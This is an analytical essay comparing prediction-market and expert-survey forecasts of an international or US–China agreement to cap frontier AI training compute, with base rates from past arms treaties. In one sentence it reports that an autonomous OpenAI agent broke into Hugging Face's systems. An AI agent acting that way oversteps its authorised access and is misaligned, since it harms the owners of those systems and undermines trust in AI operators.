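Judging by its title, something less formal than a treaty would satisfy the 2029 question, provided it limits frontier development. The title does not specify how strict the limit must be, and proposed limits differ greatly.

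*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one of the stricter limits on computing. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 1E24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and tracks AI chips to catch cheating. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that many operations. A treaty imagined at a 2023 workshop, described below, sets the cap ten thousand times higher, at 1E28.

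The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether anyone would train a model with at least 1E27 operations before June 2027, which is a tenth of the higher cap of 1E28. Two governments could agree to that higher cap without stopping anything their companies were about to do, and it would still count as a limit on frontier development. Most of the 9% presumably reflects the chance of more lenient agreements.

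The same RAND question shows how hard a cap would be to check. Its judges were to rely first on developers' statements about their training runs, then on Epoch AI's estimates, then on experts. Those sources are good enough for scoring a forecast, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating would be unlikely to accept the rival's own figures, which is why proposals for strict caps involve tracking chips.

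### A moratorium by the end of 2033

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% in March 2026, with nine traders. The conditions for a Yes include governments halting training beyond a defined capability threshold, or imposing compute or capability limits clearly intended to prevent AGI. The restriction must apply to frontier systems, so a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count. It must also have real enforcement, such as chip controls, inspections or penalties.

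The fourth condition, on who takes part, is met if the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt the moratorium, or if a smaller group adopts it and commits to enforcing it against everyone else. The smaller group would need both diplomatic pressure, such as sanctions, and credible threats to escalate, possibly including cyber or military measures. If the group's intention to enforce is unclear, the market resolves No.

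Because of the second route, either this market or the 2029 question can resolve Yes without the other. If the United States and China capped training runs and inspected each other's data centres without threatening other countries, that would be a US–China limit, but the Manifold market would stay at No until the EU and Britain joined. If the United States and the EU instead banned AGI development and threatened China with sanctions and cyberattacks for continuing, the Manifold market could resolve Yes on something close to the opposite of a US–China agreement. The 23% price covers both cooperation and coercion, without showing how likely each is.

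The price is also expensive to correct. Manifold's automated trader held about 10,000 mana in this market, so by the formula given earlier, pushing the price from 23% to 9% would cost roughly 13,500 mana in bets on No. That is about four times all the trading in the market to that point, and it would earn only about 2,300 mana in 2034 if the answer is No. The 23% therefore reflects the views of nine people, or of the few who bet the most.

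Another Manifold market, listed beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, gave a 5% chance in February 2025 that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. Its title implies that a pause that began and ended in 2027 would not count.

A market on a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027 does not need an international agreement at all. According to Manifold, any two of these are enough:

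- at least three of the five leading AI-producing countries sign a formal agreement to limit or pause some types of AI development;
- at least three of the five biggest AI labs publicly commit to slowing down and do so;
- at least three of those five countries put up substantial regulatory barriers to rapid development.

The slowdown must also be explicitly connected to AI safety, which could exclude some of the coalitions that treaty campaigners hope for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues mainly from the danger that developers will lose control of superintelligent systems, but it also lists mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability as reasons people might support a halt. If governments halted development mostly to protect jobs, the moratorium market could resolve Yes and the slowdown market No.

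### National limits

Governments can also restrict computing power at home without an international agreement. Forecasters consider this more likely, at least over long periods. Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) stood at 39.9% in June 2026, with 106 forecasters. It had changed little since December 2024, when it stood at 41.9% with 101 forecasters and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 22% to 60%.

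That number is hard to square with another from the same site. In July 2025, 52 forecasters on Metaculus answered a conditional version of the question. They put the chance of American compute restrictions before 2050 at 30% if machines reach parity with human intelligence by 2040, and at 15% if they don't. One or the other must happen, so the overall probability has to be an average of the two, weighted by the chance of parity:

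P(restrictions) = P(parity) × 30% + (1 − P(parity)) × 15%.

This cannot exceed 30% even if parity is certain, so no consistent forecaster could hold all three views. The most likely explanation is again that different people answered. Neither figure is obviously better, and together they support nothing more precise than roughly 20% to 40%.

Some of that probability may have nothing to do with fear of AI. A version of the question with a 2026 deadline closed as No. Its background text, reproduced in Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, notes that US law in May 2023 let anyone own and run any amount of hardware, and lists cryptography, cryptocurrency and the environment as possible motives for a cap besides AI. If the 2050 question is as broad, a limit on bitcoin mining to save electricity might count.

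On a related Metaculus question, twelve forecasters estimated when AIs would be able to develop AI software. They expected July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026 and April 2027 if it did not, a difference of fifteen months. That is too few forecasters to show how much effect a cap would have, and Metaculus annulled the part of the question that assumed a restriction after none was imposed.

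Reporting rules burden companies much less than caps do. In July 2025 the Manifold market *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report* gave an 18% chance of such a rule before 2026 (GPUs are the chips that developers use to train most large models). Metaculus forecasters are much more confident about rules that don't limit the size of models. In June 2026, 59 of them gave an 85% chance of an American law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. They evidently expect Congress to regulate AI, though hardly anyone expects it to cap AI soon.

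In two more national markets, from a December 2025 Manifold list, traders gave a 17% chance that any developed country would limit compute for AI training "by 2026" and a 1% chance that China would accept voluntary caps by the end of 2025. The 17% looks high if the deadline was only weeks away, but less so if "by 2026" covered all of that year.

A treaty cap on compute would generally need domestic law to bind companies, so if the United States implemented one, the national question would normally resolve Yes too. The probability of Yes on the national question should therefore be at least as high as the probability that the United States implements such a treaty by the same deadline.

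| Source | What must happen | Scope | Deadline | Date read | People | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | International | Before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| Manifold | Pause on large training runs is in effect | International | On 1 January 2028 | February 2025 | – | 5% |
| Manifold | Enforced moratorium on frontier AGI development | International | Before 2034 | March 2026 | 9 | 23% |
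| Metaculus | US restricts compute capacity | National | Before 2050 | June 2026 | 106 | 39.9% |
| Manifold | US makes large GPU buyers report usage | National | Before 2026 | July 2025 | 26 | 18% |
| Manifold | Any developed country limits training compute | National | "By 2026" | December 2025 | – | 17% |

### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development, tried a more deliberate method. They brought together about 20 experts and Metaculus "Pro Forecasters" for two days. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes the procedure.

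The organisers first drew up four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advances and whether labs and countries cooperate or compete. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The team ranked these developments, looked for government policies and lab agreements relevant to the top twenty or so, and wrote forecasting questions about those policies and agreements.

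One of the scenarios, "The Pause Perdures", describes a world that chose to stop at roughly the level of GPT-5. In a story that a group of participants wrote about how this might happen, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 a terrorist cell uses a model of that level to hack and blackmail politicians in several countries, mixing real secrets with faked audio and video. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow. After Interpol uncovers the campaign, public outrage pushes governments to act, and the United States leads the way to a treaty banning training runs above about 1E28 operations. China resists at first but gives in because only members have access to the AI chip supply chain. New chips allow central tracking and remote shutdown.

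The participants gave no probability for this treaty. The nearest question was whether the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency over large training runs, and they put that at 16%. A cap asks more than transparency, so the 1E28 treaty should be less likely than that over the same period. They also gave:

- 15% for American restrictions on compute capacity by 2027;
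- 15% for mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026;
- 7% for enforced chip firmware that tracks usage by 2028;
- 8.5% and 5% for the American and Chinese presidents, respectively, publicly opposing an AI race by 2025;
- 50% for three of the largest labs issuing a joint statement before 2027 committing to constrain the development or deployment of more capable AI.

Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred warns that the figures have "low to moderate resilience". Participants gave American compute restrictions by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and a 10% chance otherwise. If these were the same restrictions that they gave a 15% chance by 2027, the chance of such a catastrophe by 2025 could not have been above 25%, because 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% is already 15%. Yet they gave an 80% chance of one by 2030, which fits poorly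 with the other figures unless they expected most of the danger to come late in the decade.

The term "catastrophe" is also misleading. A disaster counted if it led one senior leader of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, such as a head of state or foreign minister, to publicly express concern. The participants' belief that a warning shot would triple the chance of restrictions therefore applies to warning shots with a very low bar. Blackmail that brings down politicians in five countries would be a far stronger test of the idea.

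They also expected compute restrictions to raise the chance of more than ten frontier labs in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because leading labs could no longer outspend the rest. If so, treaty designers would have to plan for inspecting more labs. The group that discussed this still thought that slower progress would outweigh any extra racing.

The story was nearly right about the timing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It also put China at least five years behind, which proved wrong within two years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one OpenAI had first shown the previous September. In the story, China signs because it needs chips that America controls. That bargain is still recognisable, since Chinese officials asked for an end to export controls in Geneva in 2024, but a country that is months behind has much less reason to accept a cap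 in return.

Workshop participants gave mandatory reporting a 15% probability. In October 2023, five months after the workshop report, Biden issued an executive order that required companies to tell the government about training runs above 1E26 operations. Whether the order counts as a Yes depends on the question's wording, but it was close to the event that participants thought unlikely. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Each change took only a president's signature, whereas a treaty that needs Senate approval is harder to adopt or abandon.

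Forecasters gave compute caps lower odds. The probability on Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), which opened the day after Aldred's report came out, had fallen to 0.1% by December 2024.

### Company pauses after September 2026

The forecasts for governments in the table all date from June 2026 or earlier, before the White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China in September and before the heads of AI companies began to argue openly for slowing down. The later forecasts concern only Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 10 October, Polymarket showed a 40% chance that the company would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

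Four months earlier, in June, Kalshi traders gave only a 13% chance to a broader event, that xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027, as listed on Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. An October pause by Anthropic for safety reasons would also count. If "pause" meant roughly the same thing on both exchanges, the chance of the broader event must have at least tripled between June and October.

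By the end of November, Anthropic had paused training of its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to Ars Technica reporting collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). This looks like a Yes under Kalshi's wording, although the exchange relies on *The New York Times* for confirmation. OpenAI backed the call for a slower pace but did not commit to specific measures. That falls short of the joint statement by three labs that the 2023 workshop gave even odds, with about a month left.

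Raising the 9% by a few points in response seems reasonable. A yes on the 2029 question would need political support in Washington, and a leading lab that has already stopped once is a more plausible ally for a limit than one lobbying against it. But a company can pause by itself and resume when it likes, and no foreign government has to trust it. The jump in the company markets therefore doesn't justify tripling the forecast for governments, which face the same obstacles as in June (verification, chips and the Senate).

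### Treaties and bodies with many members

The clearest success in multilateral AI law so far, the Framework Convention on AI, does not limit the size of models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. China took no part in negotiating it.

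The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security. It enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. A year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, no signatory had ratified it.

As with the test-ban treaty, signing the convention did not bind the United States. The convention requires governments to assess the risks of AI systems, so it could arguably have counted as a treaty that "monitors AI development", in the words of the two Metaculus questions above. Nobody has to decide whether it does, because China has not signed the convention.

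The 5% Metaculus forecast mentioned earlier is for the United States signing a treaty on autonomous weapons before 2031. A treaty without the United States is much more likely. The Geneva talks need consensus, but the UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Supporters could follow the route of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a General Assembly majority negotiated in 2017 and which entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state. Such a treaty would be much less useful if the countries building the weapons stayed out.

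Forecasters are more optimistic about an international body. In July 2026, 86 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35% chance of a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029. To count, the organization must include at least three G7 countries. The main factors listed on the question page are mostly about American opposition to international oversight of AI, but the page also notes that AI disasters could force countries to cooperate.

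American opposition matters less here than it does for a US–China limit. Any three of the other six G7 countries would be enough, and three of those six are in the EU, so a purely European organisation could reach three members. The title also doesn't require the body to have any power. A secretariat in Paris that published testing guidelines would qualify, even though it wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. The agency in the 2023 workshop's "Gatekeeper" picture, by contrast, was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and was meant to prevent rival superintelligences. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, comes close to qualifying. Its founding members include Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, but it is a network of national bodies, not an organisation in its own right.

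The forecasts of 35% for this question and 9% for a US–China limit therefore differ mostly because the questions require different things of the two countries with the most computing power. For an agency that can inspect American and Chinese data centres, the 9% is the better starting point, and the estimate should be lower still.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the newest candidate for a multilateral agreement. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over the Council of Europe's convention. But G20 members usually agree on communiqués,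 and a text that both countries could accept would probably be a general political commitment.

A forecasting question on the compact would have to specify whether Yes means a launch, a text with that name, or a text that both the United States and China endorse. A launch with a few dozen countries is quite likely if Britain uses its presidency to push for it. American and Chinese endorsement of a sentence about human control is less likely but still a real possibility, since Biden and Xi agreed on one about nuclear weapons in Lima. Neither outcome would resolve the 2029 question to Yes, because a commitment to human control does not cap what countries may build.

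## What surveys of experts and superforecasters have asked

Researchers have mostly asked experts whether governments should make an AI agreement, what would bring one about, or how likely some related event is, rather than how likely an agreement is. The clearest exception is the small 2023 workshop described above, which produced a 16% estimate for a US–China transparency treaty. Anyone who cites a survey on the odds of a treaty is therefore probably inferring them from answers to a different question.

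### Routes to a binding agreement

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses from foreign-policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026, though 237 people answered every section. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that a plurality of respondents saw a US–China agreement as the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement on AI governance. They give neither the size of that plurality nor a probability that any such agreement will happen.

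How likely an agreement is and which route is most likely to produce one are separate questions. Even if every respondent gave a binding agreement by 2035 a 3% chance, most of them could still name Washington and Beijing as the likeliest route to it. Brandt and Segal call the bilateral route "a dim prospect" in their shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, but that is their own comment on US–China relations.

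The question closest to a forecast asked respondents to place AI governance in 2035 on a slider, from each major country running its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement, which scored 100. The median answer was 29 and the mean 32. More than 80% of respondents chose a number below 50, and 52% chose one below 30. A score of 29 does not mean a 29% chance of common rules, because someone who is sure of weak, patchy cooperation and someone who sees a 29% chance of full coherence and otherwise expects none could both choose it.

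Respondents also judged how various events would affect governance. More than 70% thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition, and more than 70% thought the same of a serious AI accident. Based on the second result, the shorter article describes an accident as "the most likely trigger for change". That goes further than the full results, because respondents rated the effect of an accident without ranking it against other triggers.

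Respondents also disagreed about how many actors will be able to build frontier models by 2035, with 54% expecting dozens of states and other actors and 46% expecting two or three. If there are dozens, a limit that binds only the US and Chinese governments would leave out many developers. The case for focusing on a bilateral deal is stronger if there are only two or three.

CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of partner institutes. Of those who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia, and 41% were 65 or older. Seventy-three percent considered themselves familiar with international relations, and 39% with technical developments in AI. The answers are reasonable evidence of how the American foreign-policy establishment sees the problem, but much weaker evidence of which agreements China would sign.

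### What national security practitioners want

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. The survey found that 61% thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% thought it should not and 17% were uncertain. Another 14 people chose "Other", mostly to give qualified support. Some of them doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement.

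This question concerns what Washington should do, so a respondent could answer yes while thinking that China would never agree or that the Senate would block an agreement. Only 44% of the same respondents rated international coordination as effective against catastrophic AI risk, the lowest figure for any approach, while roughly three-quarters rated model testing highly. If 61% favour pursuing agreements and 56% do not rate coordination as effective, at least 17% must hold both views. They may think an agreement is worth pursuing despite low odds of success.

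Support was strongest, at 96%, for having humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi had already affirmed in Lima. Among the 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons, 72% backed confidence-building measures for AI (steps that reduce suspicion or misunderstanding between rivals), 62% backed prohibitions on specific uses, and 26% were content to rely on informal norms alone.

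The survey closed just before a run of AI security incidents that summer. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili points out that the last answers came in shortly before news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If accidents push people towards common rules, as the CFR respondents expected, support for such rules may have risen since.

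### Forecasts of nuclear safeguards

The Institute for Security and Technology came closer to forecasting agreements in 2022, when it began working with Metaculus' Pro Forecasters to estimate the chance that confidence-building measures between nuclear rivals would succeed. Pro Forecasters rank in the top 2% of the site's users. The institute chose the United States and China as the first pair and was particularly concerned with AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give launch orders.

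The first report, from September 2022, deals with risks. The team imagined worst-case scenarios, worked out which trends would lead to them, and asked the forecasters about those trends, mostly up to 2028. The median forecasts were 27% for Chinese military action in contested territory that killed at least five people, 19% for a deadly air or maritime incident between American and Chinese forces, and 5% for China abandoning its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The report gave no probabilities for the measures themselves. The partners planned to expand the questions and draw up recommendations.

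Two of the risk forecasts still say something about agreements. The Pro Forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of nuclear command by 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. A Yes also required credible public reporting of the fact by 2038. One forecaster's reasoning shows how much that condition mattered:

- United States: 60% chance of integration × 35% chance that the public finds out = 21%.
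- China: 70% × 15% = 10.5%.

This person thought China was more likely to adopt neural networks but half as likely to produce a Yes. Secrecy on that scale would be a serious obstacle to a ban on neural networks in nuclear command, because each government would have to detect something its rival might keep hidden for a decade. The practitioners who answered the nuclear section in 2026 broadly agreed that there are not yet robust ways to verify AI in these systems. A promise that humans will make the launch decision is easier to agree on, partly because neither side expects to check it.

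*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked for the probability of particular measures, though these concerned nuclear weapons in general. Its 110 experts and 41 superforecasters answered two surveys a month apart, and the median participant spent nine hours on them. The measures included a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews" by all of those states, in which each looks for ways its own weapons could be used by accident.

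The median expert gave each of the two measures that participants liked best, the network and the reviews, a 15% chance of adoption, on a time frame consistent with a decision within three years. The median superforecaster gave the network 10% and the reviews 7%. Participants then estimated the chances if someone spent $500 million on getting the measures adopted. The experts' figures rose to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews, and the superforecasters' rose to 18% and 10%.

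The 15% forecast for the nuclear network doesn't carry over directly to an AI crisis channel between Washington and Beijing, because the network needs nine governments and the channel needs two. If the nine governments decided independently, each would need about an 81% chance of joining for all nine to join with 15% probability, since 0.81⁹ ≈ 0.15. Two governments with the same 81% chance would both join about 66% of the time. If the nine always made the same decision, the figure for two would stay at 15%. Governments do influence one another, so the probability for two lies somewhere between 15% and 66%, and these surveys can't narrow that range much.

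Williams and colleagues also asked how various events would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Summits between adversaries made no difference to the median respondent's estimate. This forecast is about war, so it does not show whether summits produce agreements, but it suggests that these specialists do not expect much from a meeting alone.

### Governments acting alone

The largest regular survey on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. It began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and the institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The panel's monthly surveys have covered subjects from robotics to security and geopolitics.

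A survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 included a question about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

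A government can do this alone, so the figure is not an estimate for an agreement and can't be compared with the Metaculus crowd's 9% for a US–China limit.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by all foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Forecasters who expected an early restriction had pointed to Anthropic's own decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model and to enforcement powers that the EU was about to gain under its AI Act. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary. The same argument applies to treaties, since public pressure for an intergovernmental limit may ease if the leading companies pause on their own.

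*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports estimates from six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that an American developer builds it by 2035. Over three hours, they made estimates, discussed them and revised them, without having to reach a consensus. The average was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. Forecasters averaged 28% and experts 40%. Discussion changed the estimates very little, since the first estimates explained about 90% of the variation in the final ones.

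The Metaculus crowd gave a 13% chance to a similar event, the development of "transformative AI" through a government project. The different definitions must explain some of the gap between 13% and 34%, and the estimate from a workshop of eleven people could easily have been higher or lower by chance.

The forecast bears on agreements because "government-led" meant that the government decides when training starts and stops. A president with that power could promise a foreign leader to halt a training run, whereas a president who only regulates private companies would need a law or the companies' consent. But the participants expected such a project mainly because of military competition with China, which may also make Washington less willing to accept a limit.

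A compute limit can also be a poor indicator of where AI is heading. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023 and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then used estimates from eight superforecasters to measure how much the answer to a question would be expected to change a forecaster's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

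A platform question on compute restrictions scored 0.13% of the maximum possible value. The best interview question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and meets an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%, nearly fifty times as much. A low score can mean that the forecasters thought restrictions were unlikely or would make little difference to the danger. Either way, the eight superforecasters would learn much more about long-run risk from how governments handle a disaster than from a forecast of compute caps.

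### Why forecasts of AI progress matter

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about several threats to humanity, including AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's first accuracy results in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

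One miss on an event given an 8.6% chance would prove little, but the same groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, and the newer panel has repeated the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems.

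Forecasters who expect slow progress have less reason to expect a treaty soon, because governments seldom negotiate limits on a technology that seems manageable. Progress affects the chance of a treaty mainly through accidents. In the May and June 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, experts thought it had a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

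Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a US–China limit by 2035 has a 5% chance without such an event and a 15% chance with one. The threefold increase matches what the 2023 workshop participants expected for American compute restrictions after a much milder catastrophe. The overall chance is then

0.31 × 15% + 0.69 × 5% ≈ 8%.

If faster progress raised the chance of a disaster from 31% to 60%, the overall chance of a limit would be 11%. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 31% but governments were much more responsive, with a 40% chance of a limit after a disaster, the overall chance would be about 16%. In this example, how governments react matters more than how fast AI progresses, and AI experts have no special insight into how governments will react.

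AI progress can also make agreement harder. The more a government expects to gain from leading, the more it gives up by accepting a limit. Concern about powerful models can lead a government to exclude foreigners without negotiating, as it did with the American order of June 2026. Treaties are slow to negotiate, and forecasters in the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy to adapt.

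Expectations about that time differ widely. Sixty-three percent of the national security practitioners expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May, reports a median expert date of 2050 for AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century. The second milestone is harder to reach, but that probably doesn't explain the whole eighteen-year gap. Two people who hold these different views could agree entirely about American and Chinese politics and still give very different odds for a treaty by 2035.

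Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress suggest that disasters, government alarm and intense competition will all come earlier than they assumed. The combined effect on agreements could go either way, so it would be a mistake to raise every treaty forecast in response. The underestimates are a better reason to distrust narrow forecast ranges and to check when a forecaster last updated.

The surveys offer a few cases in which subject experts and skilled forecasters answered the same question:

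| Event | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear-armed states join a crisis communications network | 15% | 10% |
| All nuclear-armed states adopt failsafe reviews | 15% | 7% |
| A US government-led project builds the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold | 40% | 28% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI release by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
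| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 (asked in 2022) | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the higher number on three of the four questions about government action. They may know of openings that generalists miss, or they may overrate the chances of policies they have spent their careers on. The second explanation seems quite plausible for the nuclear measures, which participants said they most wanted. The Olympiad result favours the experts, but it tested knowledge of AI, so it is weak evidence of who is better at predicting what nine governments will sign. The two nuclear forecasts have a three-year horizon and can't be judged until about late 2027.

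## The base rates forecasters cite, and what follows from them

Few of the people who forecast US–China AI agreements write down their reasons. By August 2025, 22 people had forecast on Metaculus whether both countries would be party to an AI treaty, and the question had three comments. In June 2026, the question about limiting frontier AI development before 2029 had 144 forecasters and five comments. The written reasoning comes from a few published rationales, the reports of forecasting projects, and essays for or against a deal.

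On Metaculus, 11 people put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did neither. They may have expected worse relations to make a treaty less likely, but some or all of the gap may come from the two forecasts ending at different times. Once the condition came true, Metaculus annulled the second half of the question, leaving it at 5%, while forecasters could keep lowering the first as the deadline approached.

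The Metaculus Pro Forecasters explained their use of past cases more fully. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that, for their 2022 forecast of deadly Chinese military action in contested territory, the forecasters started with earlier incidents that would have met the criteria, such as clashes on the Indian border, and then adjusted for recent events. They argued at length about the deadly 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley because public information did not settle whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control. Forecasters of AI agreements similarly have to decide whether the Lima statement was an agreement before they can count past agreements.

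### No change by the deadline

The simplest argument is that there is no agreement now, so there will probably be none by the deadline. This is a good default, especially for short deadlines, because governments leave most things as they are in most years. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of long-range geopolitical forecasts written up in 2022 and 2023, focuses on variables with low base rates of change because they give forecasters a fair chance over five or ten years. Arms treaties between the United States and China are one such variable.

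The argument doesn't give a probability, though. Two people can both expect no change while one puts the chance of change at 1% and the other at 20%. To choose between those figures, a forecaster has to look at how often the status quo has changed in past cases.

### Past agreements between the two countries

The United States and China have made many binding agreements. On 17 September 1980, less than two years after establishing diplomatic relations, they signed deals on civil aviation, shipping and consulates, and a textile agreement that set quotas on Chinese exports. They signed a trade agreement in January 2020. A forecaster who counts all binding agreements would conclude that the two countries sign one whenever both see a benefit.

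The United States and China have agreed on much less in security. Their defence ministries signed an agreement in 1998 to consult about safety at sea. In 2014 they exchanged memoranda on notifying each other of major military activities and on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. None of these limits what either side may build. Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*, writes that the United States had not reached a substantive bilateral arms control agreement with China, or even set up permanent lines of communication on nuclear weapons.

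China does sign such agreements with other countries. In 2009 it and Russia agreed to notify each other when either launches a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km towards the other. This was China's first bilateral arms control agreement, and in 2020 the two countries extended it for ten years. China's record with Russia therefore suggests a higher base rate than its record with the United States, but these questions are about the United States.

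### How long treaties take

Even willing governments need time. The dates below run from the opening of official talks to signature.

| Treaty | Talks opened | Signed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (US, USSR, UK) | 31 October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 4.8 |
| SALT I (US, USSR) | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 2.5 |
| START I (US, USSR) | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 9.1 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (multilateral) | January 1982 | 16 September 1987 | 5.7 |

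The average is 5.5 years, but the start dates are debatable. For the Montreal Protocol, the table uses the first meeting of the UN working group on ozone, but talks on the protocol itself began in December 1986, nine months before signature.

If the Geneva meeting of May 2024 counts as the opening of talks on AI, a US–China treaty would be signed in November 2026 at the pace of SALT I, in November 2029 at the average pace, and in June 2033 at the pace of START I. But Geneva was hardly the start of a negotiation, since the two delegations expected to have different conversations, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On a stricter count, talks about limiting AI have not opened yet. If they opened at the start of 2027, a treaty would have to be negotiated faster than all four treaties in the table to be signed before 2029, and faster than three of them to be signed before 2031.

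The table also leaves out talks that failed. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over troop levels in Central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without signing an agreement. Lead times from signed treaties show how long successful talks take, but a forecaster still has to estimate how often talks succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that talks on an AI limit have a 25% chance of opening in early 2027, that half of such talks eventually succeed, and that one success in four comes within four years, as in the table. The chance of a signed limit before 2031 is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 3%. That is close to the 5% that Metaculus forecasters gave for a verifiable accord limiting AGI by the end of 2030.

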